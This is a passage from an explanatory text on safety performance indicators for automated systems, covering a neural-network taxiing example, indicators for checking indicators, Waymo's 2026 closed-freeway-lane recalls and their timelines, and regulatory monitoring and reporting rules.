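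After the second change, a vehicle whose sensor froze at full speed on a wet road would brake too late. But at 20 FIT, a fleet of 4,000 vehicles would average one freeze every 1,250 days, so the operator could go for years without a collision and conclude that both changes were safe.

Denney and Pai look for drift by measuring the safeguards instead of waiting for accidents. Their example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway's centre line using a neural network and a camera. The target is at most one excursion off the side of the runway per million taxi operations. Showing with 95% confidence that an airport meets this target would take three million operations without an excursion, so they also attach indicators to the safeguards meant to prevent one.

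One barrier switches off the neural network when its position estimate goes wrong. It worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%, and the indicator allows at most two failures in ten operations under similar conditions. If the airport then lets aircraft drift further before the switch-off, to get them off the runway sooner, Denney and Pai insist that the operator keep counting failures by the original definition. Otherwise the count would not show the effect of the relaxed rule.

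In the example, the operator counts four failures in ten operations. The update for a barrier that either works or fails has the same form as the one for failure rates, with successes divided by attempts: (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%. The four failures also raise the estimated chance of obscured runway markings, from 5% to 6.7%. Putting both into the bow-tie model of the hazard gives:

| Situation | Estimated probability of an excursion | Compared with the approved level |
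|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Later switch-off of the neural network | 2.4 in 100,000 | 1.5 times |
| Emergency braking relaxed too | 24 in 100,000 | 15 times |

The first change leaves the hazard in the same broad risk category, so an operator who looked only at the category would miss the increase. The second change breaches the target, even though no aircraft has left the runway.

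The numbers are illustrative, and some are inconsistent. The approved level of 1.6 in 100,000 is already above the limit of 1 in 100,000 for these conditions. That limit uses up the whole allowance for the airport, although only a tenth of taxi operations take place in such conditions. The example also counts the six operations without a failure as successes for the barrier. If the markings were obscured only four times, the barrier was needed four times and failed every time. Its estimate would then be 24/36, or 67%, and the risk would rise by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 1.5.

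Ten operations is also a very small sample. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would exceed the limit of two failures in ten operations 47% of the time. The operator would need a longer record before blaming the relaxed rule, but it could restore the old rule in the meantime.

### Checking the indicators

An indicator gives no warning if nobody has tied one to the claim that fails. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators for the indicators. Besides the check for losses that came without warning, they suggest looking for these signs:

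| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A high-level indicator fails while all the lower-level ones look normal | The lower-level indicators predict too little |
| An indicator fails again before engineers have finished analysing its last failure | The safety team can't keep up, and needs an immediate stopgap |
| Engineers can't find the cause of a failure | The vehicles record too little diagnostic data |
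| Failures keep occurring and the data reveal no pattern | The set of indicators may be weak |
| The same indicator fails again after a fix | The fix did not work |
| High-level failures still come as a surprise after engineers have revised the indicators | The revision did not help |
| Failures continue after the operator has restricted the vehicles | The operator needs tighter restrictions, or has to ground the fleet |

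Ratiu and colleagues present these as a starting point and have not tested them on a fleet. Most need little more than a dated list of failures, analyses and fixes, which an operator should have anyway.

### Waymo's vehicles in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The company's account is in the 2 July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The 17 June version has the same history but only outlines the remedy. Press reports cover the second round of incidents in the autumn.

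| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One vehicle passes ramp closure signs and enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review, and restricts freeway driving until it has new operating measures |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
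| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation receive new software. Freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software again |
| 9 November | Three more vehicles enter closed lanes |
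| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless vehicles from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes |

The June remedy was meant to help the vehicles recognise construction zones better, weigh those zones more heavily against other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the second recall covers 4,488 vehicles of two generations and that the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries in those eleven incidents. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, gives the dates of the November update and the filing.

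California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department pointed to three vehicles that entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November and one that tried to pass police cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. The state wants proof that the vehicles reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no date for lifting the ban (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

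These dates allow some intervals to be worked out:

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| First listed event to first committee meeting | 9 |
| Bay Area events to committee meeting | 1 |
| First listed event to decision to recall | 58 |
| First listed event to new software on every vehicle | 79 |
| Return to freeways to first incident in the second recall | 98 |
| First incident in the second recall to California's restriction | 41 |

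None of these is the fault detection time, which starts when the fault occurs. The June recall covers software on vehicles produced since March 2022, and the filing does not identify the release that introduced the problem. The filing also omits how Waymo learned of each event, whether any safety indicator gave a warning, and how many freeway closures its vehicles handled correctly. Without the number of closures, readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the thirteen events.

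An earlier Waymo recall is better documented. It concerned vehicles that set off again while a school bus was still signalling. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo released the software on 20 August 2025, and the first known event followed 33 days later, on 22 September. Waymo decided on a fix 38 days after that, on 30 October, after event rates had risen.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman, the safety engineer behind UL 4600, criticises Waymo's response in the spring, pointing out that no action is apparent after the single event of 11 April and that seven vehicles entered closed lanes in May despite the measures taken in April. The Phoenix vehicles missed signs on ramps, while the Bay Area vehicles drove between cones, partly to avoid other hazards, but both groups of events violated the claim that the vehicle stays out of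 closed lanes. An indicator tied to that claim would have shown in May that the first fix was too narrow, and on 9 November that the latest update had not solved the problem.

Waymo could not have confirmed in three days that the November update worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every 4.6 days, so even with no improvement there would be about a 50% chance of three days without an incident. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all would take 14 days without an incident, and showing a tenfold reduction would take 139. These figures assume that incidents are independent and that the amount of freeway driving stays constant. But incidents cluster, because vehicles with the same software make the same mistake at the same closure. The thirteen events in the spring fell on only three dates. An operator should therefore count closures as well as vehicles, and wait longer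 before trusting a fix.

The fleet operator can also react to a cluster within minutes. If one vehicle enters a closed lane, the operator can route the rest of the fleet around that stretch of road before anyone has found the cause. To do this, the operator needs evidence from outside the vehicle's perception, such as a closure notice, a call from the police or a report from a remote operator who sees cones on the wrong side.

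### Rules for monitoring and reporting

UL 4600 requires developers to build safety performance indicators into the safety case, collect violations and use them to improve the product. As Ratiu and colleagues summarise the standard, developers cannot rely only on "lagging" indicators, which count harm or incidents that have already happened. They also need "leading" ones, such as unexpected activations of a backup, that can give a warning before a serious loss. They must review the indicators whenever they update the software, and link the data to the software version that produced them. Developers could then see which release introduced a fault like Waymo's. None of the clauses in the summary sets a deadline for telling a regulator.

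UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority. The broader UN regulation on automated driving, which is not yet in force, also contains monitoring and reporting duties. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles impose reporting duties on manufacturers, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. Reporting deadlines depend on the jurisdiction and the type of event, so an operator has to check the legal text in force where its vehicles drive.

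In the United States, a manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. Waymo's board decided on the recall on 8 June, 58 days after the first listed event, and NHTSA (2026) dates the company's report to 12 June, within the limit. This deadline limits how long a company can take to report a known defect, but not how long it can take to recognise one.
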